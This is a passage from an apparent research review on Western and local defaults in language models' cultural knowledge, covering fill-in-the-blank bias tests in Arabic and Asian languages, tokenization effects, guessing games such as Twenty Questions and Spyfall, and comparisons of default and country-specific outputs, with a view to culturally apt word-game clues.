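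The averages also don't show how much the results differ between types of entity. GPT-3.5 preferred Western women's names in 69% of pairs but Western authors in only 44%. For places of worship, the Arab entities are mosques and the Western ones are churches. XLM-R large preferred the church in 84% of these pairs, even though one of the test sentences describes prayers during Ramadan.

Putting a few Arab entities before the sentence as examples lowered most models' scores, while the label "[Arab]" had little effect. This suggests that cultural prompting may need more than a one-word hint, at least for these older models.

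Newer models may do better, but it is hard to tell by how much, because the scores depend heavily on which model judges the answers. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer CAMeL's neutral prompts, and GPT-5 rated 86.5% of the answers free of cultural bias. But when GPT-4o answered the researchers' own English questions about everyday customs, one judge model rated 10% of the answers unbiased and another rated 99%.

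### Stories and sentiment

CAMeL's names also work as a test for stereotypes. Naous, Ryan and colleagues asked models in Arabic for a story about a character with a given name, and then compared the adjectives in stories about Arab and Western characters. They used the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (odds of the adjective in Western stories) ÷ (odds in Arab stories)

where the odds are the number of times the adjective appears divided by the number of times all others do. If "poor" appeared 5 times for every 1,000 other adjectives in Western stories and 20 times in Arab ones, the ratio would be 0.25.

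"Poor" was more typical of the Arab stories in all the models, and many of these stories opened with a character born into a poor and modest family. "Wealthy" was more typical of stories about Western men, but not of stories about Western women.

To test sentiment classification, the researchers put Arab and Western entities into the same sentences and asked models whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral. Swapping a dish or a name should not change the answer. Nearly all the models made more false negative judgements when the entity was Arab. False positive judgements showed no clear pattern, and overall accuracy hardly differed.

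These results concern stereotypes rather than a skewed default, so they do not show which clues a model would give.

### Camellia and nine Asian languages

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. The nine languages cover six cultures, since Urdu represents Pakistani culture and the last four all represent Indian culture. Native speakers chose and sorted 19,530 entities and collected 2,173 contexts from social media.

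The researchers adapted the entity types to each place, using cricket clubs for India and Pakistan and football clubs elsewhere. They left out clothing because people in China and Japan now wear traditional dress mainly on special occasions, so natural posts about it are scarce.

Camellia defines the West as the United States, Canada, Mexico and Europe, and acknowledges that this excludes Australia, New Zealand and South America. Tequila therefore counts as Western, and Australian authors do not appear. Dai and colleagues included Oceania but not Mexico or continental Europe, so the two studies' "Western" results cover different groups of countries.

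The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Aya Expanse 32B and Gemma 3 27B. When the context called for a local entity, the models usually scored between 30 and 40%. Individual results ranged from about 5% for dishes in Chinese and Urdu to nearly 75% for authors in Japanese and Vietnamese. Qwen, a Chinese model, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

A Western default in English does not necessarily carry over to other languages. Naous, Savit and colleagues describe scores of 30 to 40% as a struggle. These scores are poor for sentences that rule out Western entities, but they also mean that the models preferred the local entity in 60 to 70% of pairs. Scores were only slightly higher in neutral contexts, which suggests that the models often default to local entities in these languages. Tan and colleagues found something similar for questions in Chinese. They classed 38 to 48% of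 ordinary model answers as East Asian and only 8 to 14% as Western.

In English translations of the same Asian contexts, the Camellia scores rose to between 40% and 70%. The researchers suspect that English training text rarely mentions many of the Asian entities. A clue giver that plays with people in Asia therefore appears least likely to suggest something local when it plays in English.

The sentiment results also differ from those for Arabic. Llama and Gemma tended to link Western entities with negative sentiment, while Qwen often linked Asian entities with positive sentiment, especially in the Indian languages.

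In the last test, the models read a paragraph and had to pick out the entity it mentioned. The table shows accuracy for local entities minus accuracy for Western ones, in percentage points. A negative number means the model did better with Western entities.

| Language | Llama | Qwen | Aya | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −1.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
| Japanese | 7.6 | 18.9 | 8.8 | 16.4 |
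| Korean | 9.7 | 16.5 | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| Vietnamese | −13.5 | −14.3 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Urdu | −4.7 | −5.0 | 0.1 | 21.1 |
| Hindi | 10.1 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 6.8 |

All four models also did better with Indian entities in Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. Only Llama and Qwen did clearly better with Western entities, and only in Vietnamese and Urdu. When the researchers repeated the test in English, 20 of the 24 gaps were under six points, and the four larger ones favoured Pakistani or Indian entities. Recognising a name is easier than producing it, so a model may understand a local clue that it would not give.

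### Why a model may miss local names

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that the higher frequency of Western entities in training text only partly explains why models prefer them in Arabic. They expanded CAMeL to 58,086 entities and 367 contexts, each in Arabic and English, so they could give a model the same passage in either language. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama 3.3 70B picked out the right entity.

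| Entity type | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Football clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Dishes | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

The model recognised nearly all the Arab women's names in English but missed more than a third of them in Arabic. Naous and Xu looked for causes in the Arabic language and in how models process it.

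They first counted how often each entity appears in mC4, a large public collection of web text, because the developers had not published the models' training data. The models did best with entities that appear about 1,000 to 100,000 times and worse with rare ones, as expected, but they also did worse with those that appear more than a million times.

Many of these very common entities are also ordinary words. "Makloube" is a rice dish, but the same Arabic word means "flipped". "Lasagna" has no second meaning in Arabic, so a model has less trouble recognising it. Arabic also has no capital letters to mark names, as English does. To test this explanation, Naous and Xu took the 100 most common place names in each Arab country and used a dictionary to check which had other meanings. Most models found close to 90% of the names that had no other meaning, but even models with around 70 billion parameters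 found barely 70% of those that did.

A related problem comes from other languages written in Arabic script. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouezzane looks the same as the Persian word for "weight". Models were less accurate with Arab places and dishes whose names are common in Persian, Urdu and similar languages. The problem was smaller for people's names, perhaps because those languages use them as names too.

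The last explanation concerns the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces. Models did worst with place names that were a single token, especially if the word had another meaning. Naous and Xu suggest that the place and the ordinary word are harder to tell apart when they share a token. The problem was worst in models with very large Arabic vocabularies.

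These results on causes are all correlations because Naous and Xu compared existing words and existing models. They did not train the same model with different tokenizers or remove a word's second meaning from the training text. Common words are more likely both to have several meanings and to be single tokens, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The researchers directly changed only the entity or the language of the passage. Both changes affected accuracy, but switching to English changes many things besides double meanings, including how well the model processes the text.

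Double meanings in the local language explain the results from Asia less well than those from Arabic. If they were the main cause of a Western preference, translating the sentence into English should lower the bias scores. Naous and Xu found lower scores in English than in Arabic for nearly every type of entity, but in Camellia the scores went up after translation.

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) provides stronger causal evidence that tokenization affects a string's probability. It compared strings that just made it into a tokenizer's vocabulary with strings that just missed it, and found that models gave significantly more probability to a string when it was a single token than when it was split. Most of the experiments used small English models, so the size of the effect in Arabic or Hindi is unknown, but it could distort the Cultural Bias Score. If the tokenizer keeps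 "whisky" whole and splits "hibiscus", "whisky" may get a higher probability partly for that reason. Camellia multiplies the probabilities of an entity's tokens instead of averaging them, which gives the probability of the whole word but does not remove this advantage.

Naous, Savit and colleagues found that a model tended to have lower bias scores in a language when its tokenizer had more tokens in that language's script. This seems to conflict with the poor results for large Arabic vocabularies. However, a model whose tokenizer has many Chinese tokens has usually been trained on a lot of Chinese text, and the extra text may explain the lower scores.

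Naous, Ryan and colleagues also ran a small experiment on grammar. Arabic speakers usually drop the word for "I", which English speakers keep. Removing it from the neutral sentences lowered BLOOM's score from 65.6 to 61.7 and GPT-3.5's from 61.7 to 60.3, but raised mT5's from 45.9 to 48.5. English-like phrasing may therefore push some models towards Western entities, though usually only slightly.

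Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied the role of training text in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, using OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public. They asked it about food and clothing in 110 cultures and traced the answers back to the data. The model produced more memorised items for cultures that appear often in the data and none for some of the rarer ones. It also favoured extremely common items whichever culture the prompt named. This too is a correlation, but it doesn't depend on guessing what the model was trained on.

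Training a model on more local text does not always make its answers more local. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that AceGPT-7B, a model adapted to Arabic, did not move towards Arab values on a standard survey. This result concerns values, though, not names or dishes. A later and larger AceGPT identified 89% of Arab dishes in Arabic passages but only 79% of Western ones, while Llama 3.3 did about equally well on both.

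### Why a good clue may fail the test

A fill-in-the-blank test can count an answer as local only if it is on the test's list of local answers. The Camellia instructions tell annotators to exclude drinks that don't belong to a particular culture, such as tea. If a model's first choice for a drink in a Hindi sentence is "tea", the score is based on less likely drinks instead, even though "tea" might be the best clue for many Indian guessers. The lists also vary in length. There are 11 Pakistani drinks and 497 Western ones, so the Urdu score for drinks depends on a few local words.

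The lists don't record who knows an entity. "Dosa" counts as Indian whether the guesser lives in Chennai or Delhi, and an obscure local dish counts as much as a famous one, although popularity may matter more than origin for guessing. The tests also don't measure the link between a clue and a target. A model may pick hibiscus as a suitable drink after prayers but fail to predict whether "hibiscus" would lead an Egyptian guesser to "tea" or to "flower".

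Choosing a Western entity is a mistake only when the context requires a local one. In the neutral sentences, either kind fits, and Naous, Ryan and colleagues say that the right default depends on the user, since an Arabic speaker living outside the Arab world may prefer the culture of the country they live in. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) criticises Naous and Xu for giving examples of cultural bias without defining it concretely.

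A request for a clue is usually closer to a neutral sentence, because it gives the target and the other words on the board but nothing that calls for a local answer, unless it also describes the guesser. Even then, the best clue may be a Western entity. A fill-in-the-blank test would class pizza as Western, but "pizza" could work better as a clue for "cheese" in India than in the United States, since Indians linked the two words more readily in the survey by Garimella and colleagues.

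## Guessing games that test knowledge of different regions

A model needs knowledge of a local dish or celebrity to use it as a clue, and one way to test that knowledge is to make the model the guesser. In *The World According to LLMs*, Lalai, Shah and colleagues (2025) had models play Twenty Questions, trying to identify a person or thing by asking yes-or-no questions. Within 20 questions, the models identified famous North Americans and Europeans about twice as often as famous people from other continents. With up to 150 questions, most of that gap disappeared, so many of the failures at 20 questions were probably not due to a lack of knowledge.

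### Twenty Questions with entities from 172 countries

Two copies of the same model play each game. One, the judge, knows the answer and replies "yes", "no" or "maybe". The other, the guesser, sees only the conversation so far. In theory, 20 perfectly chosen questions can pick out one item from about a million, because each reply can halve the possibilities.

Lalai and colleagues built a dataset called Geo20Q+, with 24,049 notable people and 8,375 things, such as foods, animals and landmarks. They ranked both by English Wikipedia page views. The main test used the 100 most-viewed people and the 100 most-viewed things from each continent. A second test used the top ten people and top ten things from each of 172 countries.

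The paper tests GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all since superseded. The averages by continent also include the older Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows the guesser's success rate as a percentage.

| Continent | People, 20 turns | People, up to 150 turns | Things, 20 turns | Things, up to 150 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 45.0 | 78.8 | 9.0 | 34.3 |
| Europe | 43.8 | 76.8 | 12.5 | 45.0 |
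| Asia | 26.5 | 72.8 | 8.0 | 43.0 |
| South America | 24.8 | 73.3 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| Africa | 21.3 | 77.8 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| Australia | 20.8 | 62.0 | 7.5 | 37.8 |

Among people, Africans trail North Americans by 24 percentage points when games are limited to 20 turns, but by only one point in the longer games. Successful longer games still took more turns for Africans, with an average of 33.5 compared with 27.5 for North Americans.

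One of the paper's sample games shows how the guesser can end up taking extra turns. The answer was A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, a scientist and poet who became president of India. After establishing that the answer was a poet, the guesser asked whether he was American, British, French or Latin American before it asked about Asia. It reached India on turn 16, then guessed Rabindranath Tagore and, oddly, the Persian poet Rumi.

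Asking about America first is a good strategy if nearly half of the likely answers are American, because either reply then rules out about half of them. But the main test uses equal numbers of people from each continent, so a "no" rules out at most a sixth of them. The guesser wasn't told this. Like a default output, its order of questions suits the answers the model treats as likely and takes extra turns on all the others.

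### Results that do not fit a Western advantage

Australia has the lowest scores for people, although it is a Western country by most definitions. A likely reason is that each continent's list has 100 people, but Australia has far fewer inhabitants than Europe or Asia, so the hundredth most-viewed Australian is probably much less famous than the hundredth most-viewed European.

The Australian result is also unstable. Lalai and colleagues ran a smaller check in which Gemini 1.5 Flash played five games for each of 50 people. Australia came first, with a 42% success rate within 20 turns, whereas the same model had found only 19% of the Australians on the full list. Australia's place in the ranking therefore changed, although the researchers describe the overall patterns as consistent.

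For things, Africa has the highest scores with either turn limit, and North America has the lowest in the longer games. Africa's lead over Europe is small enough that it could be due to chance. Within 20 turns, three of the four models did best on African things, while Gemini 2.0 scored 20% on European things and 15% on African ones. The paper doesn't break the results down by type of thing, so Africa may score higher only because its list contains more animals and world-famous monuments, which are easier to guess than universities or regional dishes.

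*ListQA* (2026), which tests models on questions that call for lists of facts, gives a different order. It groups the questions by the continent they are about and reports the best scores for the Americas and Europe and the worst for Africa and Asia. Most models scored higher on South America than on any other region outside the United States. But 78% of the questions are about North America, so the scores for other continents are based on much smaller samples.

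The results of the test with 172 countries look more like a Western advantage. Lalai and colleagues divided the countries into the Global North (23 rich countries, including Japan and South Korea) and the Global South (the other 149). Within 20 turns, Gemini 2.0 found 30.9% of the people from the North and 10.2% of those from the South. They also compared 32 Western countries with all the rest, which they call the Global East, and Gemini found 23.4% of the people from the West and 10.6% of those from the East. The other two models had similar gaps.

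With up to 150 turns, however, the paper's table shows Gemini doing better on the South than the North, by 83.9% to 71.6%. These two numbers were probably swapped by mistake, since the North did better according to the paper's text. In the same table, Gemini found 77.8% of Westerners and 70.2% of everyone else. Both comparisons cover the same people, so they should give the same overall average. Weighted by number of countries, the West and East figures average 72%, while the North and South figures average 82% as printed and 73% if swapped.

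The table appears to have at least one other mistake. Llama's scores for Western and Eastern things within 20 turns, 35.0% and 17.7%, are identical to its scores for Northern and Southern things with up to 150 turns, and are far too high for the short game. By January 2026, Lalai and colleagues had not posted a corrected version, and their project page has no correction. The 83.9% is therefore poor evidence that Gemini knew more about the South.

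### Does popularity explain the gaps?

A model should be better at identifying people who appear more often in its training text. To test whether this explains the regional gaps, Lalai and colleagues measured how well known each entity is by its Wikipedia page views and by how often its name appears in Dolma, a public collection of web text that stands in for the models' undisclosed training data. They then used regressions to estimate how much success changes as page views or frequency rise.

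The results are in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For people in the 20-turn game, the odds ratio for page views was 1.002 or 1.003, depending on the model. Lalai and colleagues take these values, so close to 1, to mean that even large increases in popularity barely matter. But each ratio is for a rise of only 1% in page views. For a tenfold rise, a ratio of 1.003 becomes

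10^(ln 1.003 ÷ 0.01) = 10^0.30 ≈ 2

So a tenfold increase in page views doubles the odds that the model finds a person. If the model finds someone 20% of the time, the odds are 0.25. Doubling them to 0.5 raises the success rate to 33%, which is not a minimal change.

Popularity may not explain the whole gap. Gemini 2.0 found 45% of North Americans and 20% of Africans within 20 turns. At a ratio of 1.003, the North Americans would need between 30 and 115 times as many page views for popularity to explain this difference, depending on how the ratio was rounded. The paper does not give page views by continent, so readers can't check whether the gap in page views is that large.

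The regressions also don't include region as a variable. Lalai and colleagues say that the gaps persist after controlling for popularity, but showing this would require comparing, for example, Africans and Europeans with the same page views. Adding each entity's continent to the regression would make this comparison.

In the test with 172 countries, the differences in fame are probably larger still. The test uses the ten most-viewed people from each country, whether it is the United States or Bhutan. A model that knew people only in proportion to their fame would do much better on the Americans than on the Bhutanese.

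In games about things, page views made almost no difference to success. Gemini 2.0 found the Eiffel Tower but struggled with the Taj Mahal, which is also well known. Popularity seems to matter more for simply recognising a name. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between page views and whether models recognised an entity, across 78 test items, so page views explained about 60% of the variation in recognition. In Twenty Questions, they explained between 15% and 29% of the variation in how many turns models needed to win 20-turn games about people, and less in the longer games. A poor question or a wrong reply can ruin a game about even a very famous person, which would weaken the link.

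The effect of an entity's popularity also varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured recall, the share of the expected facts about an entity that a model produces. Llama 4 Scout's recall was between 6% and 8% for both popular and obscure entities.

Asking the same questions about every country avoids comparing famous entities with obscure ones. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models for 11 development statistics that the World Bank publishes for each country. The models' errors were about 1.5 times as large for Sub-Saharan Africa as for North America. This is a clearer sign of uneven knowledge than the Twenty Questions results, although few people would use these statistics as clues.

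The gaps would still be harmful even if popularity explained all of them. English Wikipedia page views measure fame only among people who read English Wikipedia, so a musician whom everyone in Senegal knows may have few views. A model that fails to identify that musician is less useful to Senegalese players, even if page views predicted the failure.

### Playing in a local language

Lalai and colleagues repeated the games in Hindi, Mandarin, Japanese, Turkish, Spanish and French. They used GPT-4o to translate the instructions and entity names, and asked at least one fluent speaker of each language to check the instructions and watch about three games. The table shows Gemini 2.0's success rates, as percentages, in games of up to 150 turns.

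| Entities | English | Hindi | Mandarin | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 95 | 89 | 72 | 68 |
| European people | 87 | 83 | 81 | 76 |
| Asian things | 53 | 15 | 11 | 22 |
| European things | 49 | 25 | 23 | 26 |

The researchers conclude that language has little effect on the regional gaps, although overall success with things fell from an average of 45% in English to 10% in Turkish. Asian languages did not help with Asian entities. Gemini did better on Asian people and things than on European ones in English, but the reverse was true in Mandarin and Japanese.

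This seems to contradict *The Masked Advantage*, which found that local languages usually give better access to local knowledge, but "Asia" is too broad to test that idea. The Asian list mixes people from India, China, Japan and elsewhere, and there is no reason to expect Mandarin to help with an Indian actor. The list also contains entities that are popular on English Wikipedia, which are the ones a model is most likely to know in English. A better test would choose Chinese entities by their popularity in China and compare them with other entities in Mandarin.

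### How the filter and the judge affect the results

Many people have ties to several countries, as Elon Musk does to South Africa, Canada and the United States. To assign each entity to one country, Lalai and colleagues asked every model which of the countries named on the entity's Wikipedia page was most strongly associated with it. They kept only the entities for which all the models chose the same country, about 88% of the candidates.

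The filter probably makes the regional gaps look smaller. Models are more likely to disagree about entities they know poorly, and if more of these come from Africa or Asia, the filter removes some of the hardest cases from the lists for those regions. It also removes people whose careers span several countries, though their names could be useful clues in each of those countries.

A failed game does not show that the model lacked knowledge of the answer, because the filter kept only entities that every model had placed in the same country, though a model may sometimes have guessed the country from the name. In one game, where the answer was the University of Otago in New Zealand, the guesser used its last six questions to ask about the United Kingdom, Canada, Europe, Australia, Asia and the United States, then gave up. It could well have had knowledge of the university and failed because it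 did not ask about New Zealand.

When two copies of one model play judge and guesser, a judge that knows little about an entity may give wrong answers, and the guesser then fails however well it plays. Lalai and colleagues chose entities with Wikipedia pages to reduce this risk, since all the models had probably trained on Wikipedia. But the judge replied "maybe" in only about 1.8% of turns, so it may have answered confidently even when it was wrong. The two copies can also share a mistaken belief and win a game in which a human judge would have given different answers. Giving the judge the Wikipedia page would show how many failures come from the guesser.

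### Spyfall with local places and foods

A judge's ignorance also had visible effects in *Multicultural Spyfall* (Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026), which adapts a party game in which one of five players is a spy. The other four know a secret place or food, and the spy has to identify it from a list of 30 that everyone can see.

Each player first asks the next player one question. Each cycle after that consists of one more question, a chance for the spy to guess the secret, and a vote on who the spy is. The spy wins if they guess correctly, survive every vote, or the others vote out one of their own team. The others win if the spy guesses wrongly or is voted out. The other players therefore have to show that they know the secret without making it obvious.

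Six models (Gemini Pro and Flash, two versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B) played 9,000 games in English, Indonesian, Chinese and Egyptian Arabic. One model was the spy, and four copies of another were the opposing team. Some games used generic places such as "hospital" and "beach", while others used places or foods from Indonesia, China or Egypt. The table shows how often the spy's guess was right, as a percentage. A random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

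| Language | Generic places | Local places | Local foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.3 | – | – |
| Indonesian | 67.1 | 49.6 | 40.9 |
| Chinese | 64.2 | 54.5 | 51.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 59.5 | 33.8 | 24.4 |

Accuracy fell in all three languages when local places replaced generic ones, and fell further for food. The language stayed the same, so weak language skills alone do not explain the drop. It was largest in Egyptian Arabic, at 35 points for food, and smallest in Chinese, at 13. Even Gemini Pro, the strongest model, won 49% of its Egyptian Arabic games as the spy by guessing a generic place but only 25% by guessing a food.

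Part of the drop comes from how Wibowo and colleagues chose the lists. They wanted local entities that players could easily confuse, so the Chinese list has Peking, Tsinghua and Fudan universities, and the Indonesian list has several spiced drinks. The generic list, from the original game, includes a zoo, a submarine and a pirate ship, which are much easier to tell apart.

The study also has no list of American or British places and foods, so it can't show that models do worse on non-Western entities than on Western ones. A list with Harvard, Yale and Princeton, or with several similar American desserts, might be just as hard as the Chinese one. The local lists include some Western entities too, such as McDonald's, Pizza Hut and Shanghai Disneyland among the Chinese places.

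The comparison between the three countries is more informative, because all their lists were made using the same guidelines. Both Qwen models, which were trained heavily on Chinese text, did best as spies in the Chinese food games. The larger one won 58% of these games, compared with 45% in Indonesian and 39% in Egyptian Arabic. This fits with fill-in-the-blank tests, which also found that training text has an influence.

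Spies sometimes guessed wrong because players who had been given the secret word misled them. Spies identified loloh cemcem, a traditional Indonesian drink, only 9% of the time. Understandably, they often guessed other drinks, but some guessed martabak, a pancake-like street food. Wibowo and colleagues found that some weaker models did not know the drink and answered questions as if it were fried food. The same problem could go unnoticed in Twenty Questions, because the success rate measures only whether the guesser found the answer.

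Overall win rates can hide this lack of knowledge. A model that doesn't know Egyptian food loses as the spy, but gains from the opposing spy's mistakes when it is on the other team. In Egyptian Arabic, Gemini Pro won because the spy guessed wrong in 34% of games with generic places and 60% of games with food. The models' rankings therefore stayed much the same even though all of them guessed worse.

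### From guessing to giving clues

Guessing and clue giving test different abilities. A guesser starts with a description and asks questions to narrow down which entity fits. A clue giver starts with a target and has to come up with a good link to it, but the request may contain nothing that points towards a local link.

A model may therefore be able to identify an entity but never produce it as a clue. In English, Gemini 2.0 identified 40% of the Asian people within 20 turns and 95% when allowed up to 150. A clue giver that produces its most likely word gets no such series of hints. If its first choice for the target "poet" is "Shakespeare", the player will not see "Tagore", even if the model would have identified Tagore after a few questions. Text written for named cultures gives more direct evidence of knowledge that models don't use by default.

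Success at guessing does not show that a model can judge what other people know, either. A model could identify loloh cemcem from good answers and still misjudge whether a guesser in Jakarta has heard of it, or whether "drink" would be a better clue. All the players in both studies were models, so neither measures how people in different countries would respond.

Spyfall answers are closer to clues, since they have to make sense to teammates who share the same knowledge. But they also have to be unclear to the spy, so the best answer is often a poor clue. The Spyfall instructions warn against mentioning "patient" when the secret is "hospital", though "patient" could be an excellent clue in Codenames Duet.

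## Text written with no culture named, compared with text for named cultures

Researchers give a model the same task once with no country in the prompt and once for each of several named countries. They then measure which country's version is most similar to the one written with no country named. In most of these studies it is the American version, though not for every model or topic.

This comparison always identifies some country as closest, even if the default text is neutral. Tan and colleagues criticise survey-based tests for this reason, and argue that a test should allow a result of "no bias". Also, the same model usually writes both texts. A match with the American text therefore shows that the default resembles what the model writes for Americans, which may not be what Americans would write themselves.

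### A neighbour with no nationality

In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, all long out of date, complete sentences such as "For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". The named versions added a sentence giving the neighbour one of 110 nationalities, such as "My neighbor is Algerian", and the default version left it out. The prompts covered eight topics, including food, clothing, music and exercise. The models wrote 100 completions for each nationality and topic.

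The researchers used another model to pick out the specific items in each completion, such as dishes or singers. They then checked how many of each nationality's items also appeared in the default completions. For GPT-4 and Mistral, the overlap was highest for Western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries.

This could mean that the default is Western, or that the models write plain answers for Westerners and culturally distinctive ones for everyone else. Suppose a model gives a piano to a neighbour with no culture named and to a German neighbour, but a horsehead fiddle to a Mongolian neighbour. The default then looks German, although plenty of Mongolians play the piano too.

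The models' use of the word "traditional" suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. They used it mainly for Asian, Eastern European, African and Middle Eastern neighbours, who ate "traditional Algerian cuisine" or wore traditional dress. For clothing, nearly 100% of GPT-4's completions for African and most Asian countries contained either "traditional" or the name of the culture. Li and colleagues counted the two together, so this figure may overstate how often "traditional" itself appeared.

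They also counted explanations in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)". Such an explanation suits an outsider, since an Algerian reader would already know what harira is. These explanations were rarest for English-speaking, Western European and East Asian countries. With both kinds of wording combined, Latin American countries were among the least marked in Mistral's completions, alongside English-speaking and Nordic ones, so the pattern does not strictly divide the West from the rest.

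A one-word clue has no room to add "traditional" or text in brackets, but the same tendency could lead a model to choose a showy national symbol for an Algerian guesser when an ordinary word would work better.

### Six hundred metaphors

Chang, Qu and Li (2026) ran the comparison on a much newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, in *Metaphors We Compute By*. They asked it to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." with a metaphor grounded in a named culture, and told it to avoid tourist clichés. The prompts covered five concepts (time, death, success, family and freedom) and five countries (the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil), plus a default with no culture named. The model wrote 20 metaphors in English for each combination, 600 in total.

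A second model turned each metaphor into a vector of 3,072 numbers. The researchers averaged the 20 vectors in each group to find its centre, and measured the distance between two centres as 1 minus their cosine similarity. For each concept, they tested whether the default's centre was closer to the American centre than to another country's. They used a randomization test, shuffling the labels many times and counting how often the shuffled groups differed at least as much as the real ones. If this happens in fewer than 5% of shuffles (p < 0.05), chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

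Each cell of the table shows whether the default was significantly closer to the United States or to the country at the top of the column. A dash means no significant difference.

| Concept | Japan | China | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | – | – | US (p < 0.01) | US (p < 0.001) |
| Death | – | US (p < 0.001) | US (p < 0.001) | US (p < 0.001) |
| Success | Japan (p < 0.05) | – | – | – |
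| Family | – | – | – | – |
| Freedom | – | – | US (p < 0.05) | Brazil (p < 0.05) |

The default was closer to the United States in six of the 20 comparisons and closer to the other country in two. The remaining 12 showed no significant difference. Chang and colleagues conclude that the default often leans towards the United States, but that this depends on the concept.

With 20 comparisons and a 5% threshold in each direction, about two results would look significant by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction, a strict remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Testing 20 comparisons in two directions makes 40 tests, so the threshold falls to 0.05 ÷ 40, or 0.00125. At least four results still pass, and all of them lean towards the United States, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. But these four results cover only time and death, and the three for death are not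 independent evidence because they all use the same default and American metaphors.

Text written with no culture named was never significantly closer to text for the United States than to text for Japan, which does not fit a general Western default. The study included no European country, so it cannot show whether the metaphors about time and death lean towards the West as a whole or only towards the United States.

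Naming a culture sometimes made the model reuse the same image. In 17 of the 20 metaphors for death in India, a clay pot shatters and the air inside it merges with the sky, an image from the Hindu philosophy of Advaita Vedanta. Most of the metaphors for death in China described a fallen leaf returning to its roots, which comes from an old Chinese idiom. The average distance between two metaphors was 0.066 for death in India and 0.076 for death in China, compared with 0.228 for the default metaphors about freedom.

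This repetition also affects the test of the default. Averaging 20 different images cancels out much of what is particular to each, but the average of 17 clay pots still resembles a clay pot. The centre of a repetitive group therefore tends to lie far from the other centres, whatever the default is like. The American metaphors were fairly varied for most concepts, so the default may appear close to the United States on death partly because the Indian and Chinese metaphors lack variety. Counting each distinct image once would reduce this problem.

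The metaphors for success drew on stepwells, hand-loomed textiles and the training of classical musicians, so naming India did not always produce a single image. But all three come from India's artistic heritage, much like the "traditional" neighbours in *CULTURE-GEN*.

A local reference such as the clay pot is not necessarily a good clue. "Pot" would be a culturally grounded clue for "death" only if it clearly worked better for Indians than for others. Indians who do not know the philosophical image might be as puzzled as anyone else. The study tested one model and had no human readers, so it does not show how familiar its metaphors are in any of the five countries.

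### Advice about everyday behaviour

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) compares default answers with an outside record of each country's customs. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 short scenarios from 75 countries, based on country profiles from the Cultural Atlas website. In one scenario, a guest at a birthday party gives the host a wrapped present, and the model must advise the host what to do with it. According to the Atlas, people in Indonesia do not open gifts straight away, so the right advice there is to put the present aside.

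Three open models answered every question with and without a sentence naming the country. In one version of the task they chose between two options, and in the other they wrote their own advice. Two other models judged whether the written advice matched the documented custom, and agreed with human annotators in about 86% of cases.

The first four rows of the table show the percentage of answers that matched the custom. The last two show the lead of the five Anglophone countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) over the other 70, in percentage points.

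| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written advice, no country | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Written advice, country named | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Two options, no country | 69.9 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| Two options, country named | 75.6 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
| Anglophone lead, written advice, no country | 21.8 | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| Anglophone lead, two options, no country | 7.9 | −1.4 | 11.2 |

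With no country named, Llama's written advice matched the local custom in about 64% of the Anglophone scenarios and 42% of the others. Across the three models, naming the country raised the match rate by 15.6 to 24.4 points for the other countries but only 2.5 to 7.2 points for the Anglophone ones, whose customs the default advice already fitted fairly well. This narrowed the Anglophone lead to between 6.9 and 8.7 points.

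The lead is much smaller in the two-option version, probably because one option always describes the local custom. A model that would never suggest putting the present aside can still recognise that as a sensible answer. Even with the country named, when models chose the right option for a scenario, their written advice matched it only 65% to 81% of the time. Giving clues is more like writing advice than choosing an option, because the model has to come up with its own word, so a multiple-choice test could miss most of a Western default.

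Arif and colleagues also read 45 default answers that clashed with customs outside the Anglophone countries. All but one recommended a specific behaviour, and most followed the etiquette of a direct, punctual and egalitarian workplace. The models advised calling a colleague by first name and filling a silence in a meeting, and described a 15-minute delay as unprofessional.

Much of this advice would also suit an office in Amsterdam or Stockholm, but the Netherlands and Sweden are among the study's other 70 countries. The lead is therefore that of English-speaking countries over all the others, not of the West over the rest of the world.

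The source of the customs may exaggerate the gap. The Cultural Atlas is an Australian website that explains other cultures, so its profiles may focus on habits that would surprise an Australian. Default advice would then look worse for distant countries than it would if tested on a random sample of their customs. Another limitation is that all the prompts were in English.

### What changes inside a model when the prompt names a country

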